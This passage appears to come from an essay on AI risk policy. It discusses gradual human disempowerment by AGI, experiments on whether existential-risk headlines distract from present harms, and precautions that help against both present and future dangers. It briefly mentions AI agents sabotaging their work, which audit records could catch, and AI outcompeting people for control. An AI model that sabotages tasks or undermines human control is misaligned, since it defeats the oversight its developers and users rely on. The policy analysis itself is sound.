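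Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedies might fail. If the state supported everyone who had lost work to AI, people would depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them. People in a rich society might go on voting and shopping for a long time while losing control of its decisions. At worst, AI would compete with people for land and energy until people couldn't afford to live.

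Their argument applies more to AGI than to partial AI, because it depends on machines outcompeting people in almost every role. If AI falls short of that, some essential work still needs humans, who can refuse to do it. But a government could escape its people's control without replacing all of them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. AI that could watch a population and sort through its messages would reduce the number of people needed, even if it could not do most other jobs. Partial AI could therefore make dictatorships harder to remove, though soldiers and technicians could still turn against them.

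A more modest claim, and one easier to defend, is that today's AI could make other existential dangers worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue this in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), but don't estimate by how much. In the launch model, the size of the effect matters because it changes the best wait, which was 29 years in the worked example for humanity. If partial AI doubled the background risk from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, the best wait would shrink to about 23 years. If it halved the risk instead, by helping people contain outbreaks and secure their computers, the wait would grow to about 36 years.

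### Whether fear of AGI distracts from present harm

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called talk of existential risk fearmongering. The complaint assumes that attention to future dangers comes at the expense of present ones.

One argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which pull effort away from current problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the hype: ChatGPT excited investors and frightened people at the same time. Even if the talk did attract investment, that wouldn't mean anyone did less about present harm.

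Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

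The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings. The February and May experiments had 3,000 participants each, and the June one had 4,800.

| What people rated | First result | June result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
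| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, and in February slightly more worried about immediate harm too. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in June. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

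This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias and job losses. It provides little evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, since participants answered after a single reading. Participants could also rate every risk as more worrying, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention, which is where distraction would do most harm. Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich.

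Talk of extinction may not move people enough. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that worries about AI generally reinforce each other. Laws may not work the same way. A campaign that won support by talking about jobs might get a law about jobs, which would do nothing to make AGI safe.

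### Precautions that serve both, and those that force a choice

Many precautions help both with careless use of AI now and with AGI that arrives before people are prepared. If a hospital keeps records of what its AI did, doctors can trace a misdiagnosis, and a developer can use similar records to catch an agent sabotaging its work. Outside testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection also help with both. So do secure computers and DNA screening, which protect people from human attackers as well as from AI.

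Other measures help with one problem but make the other somewhat worse. A cap on computing power might delay AGI, but it wouldn't have prevented the Dutch risk scores, which needed far less computing power than a frontier model. It might also hold back a more reliable medical AI. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards. But a school that can't afford commercial security software might depend on a free model, and restrictions would leave more power with the few companies that own closed models. He suggests public ownership and non-profit development as partial remedies.

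Limits on AI's autonomy would address both dangers, but they would be expensive to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more valuable the forbidden uses are, the harder companies will try to get around the rules, and that countries with strict limits could fall behind countries without them. They see such limits mostly as stopgaps.

The hardest choice is how much power to give governments over AI. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that keeping anyone from getting dangerous AI would require licences for new models, bans on open ones and ever wider controls as the technology spread. If partial AI is all there will ever be, that is a lot of government control to accept for dangers that better defences could mostly contain. Those defences may not be enough if AGI is coming, since secure computers would not protect a hospital from a misaligned superintelligence.

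Better defences are worth paying for whether or not AGI is reached. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the public gets abilities like those of the best models within months, so withholding a dangerous model delays public access only briefly. The delay helps most if hospitals, schools and power companies use it to fix their systems.
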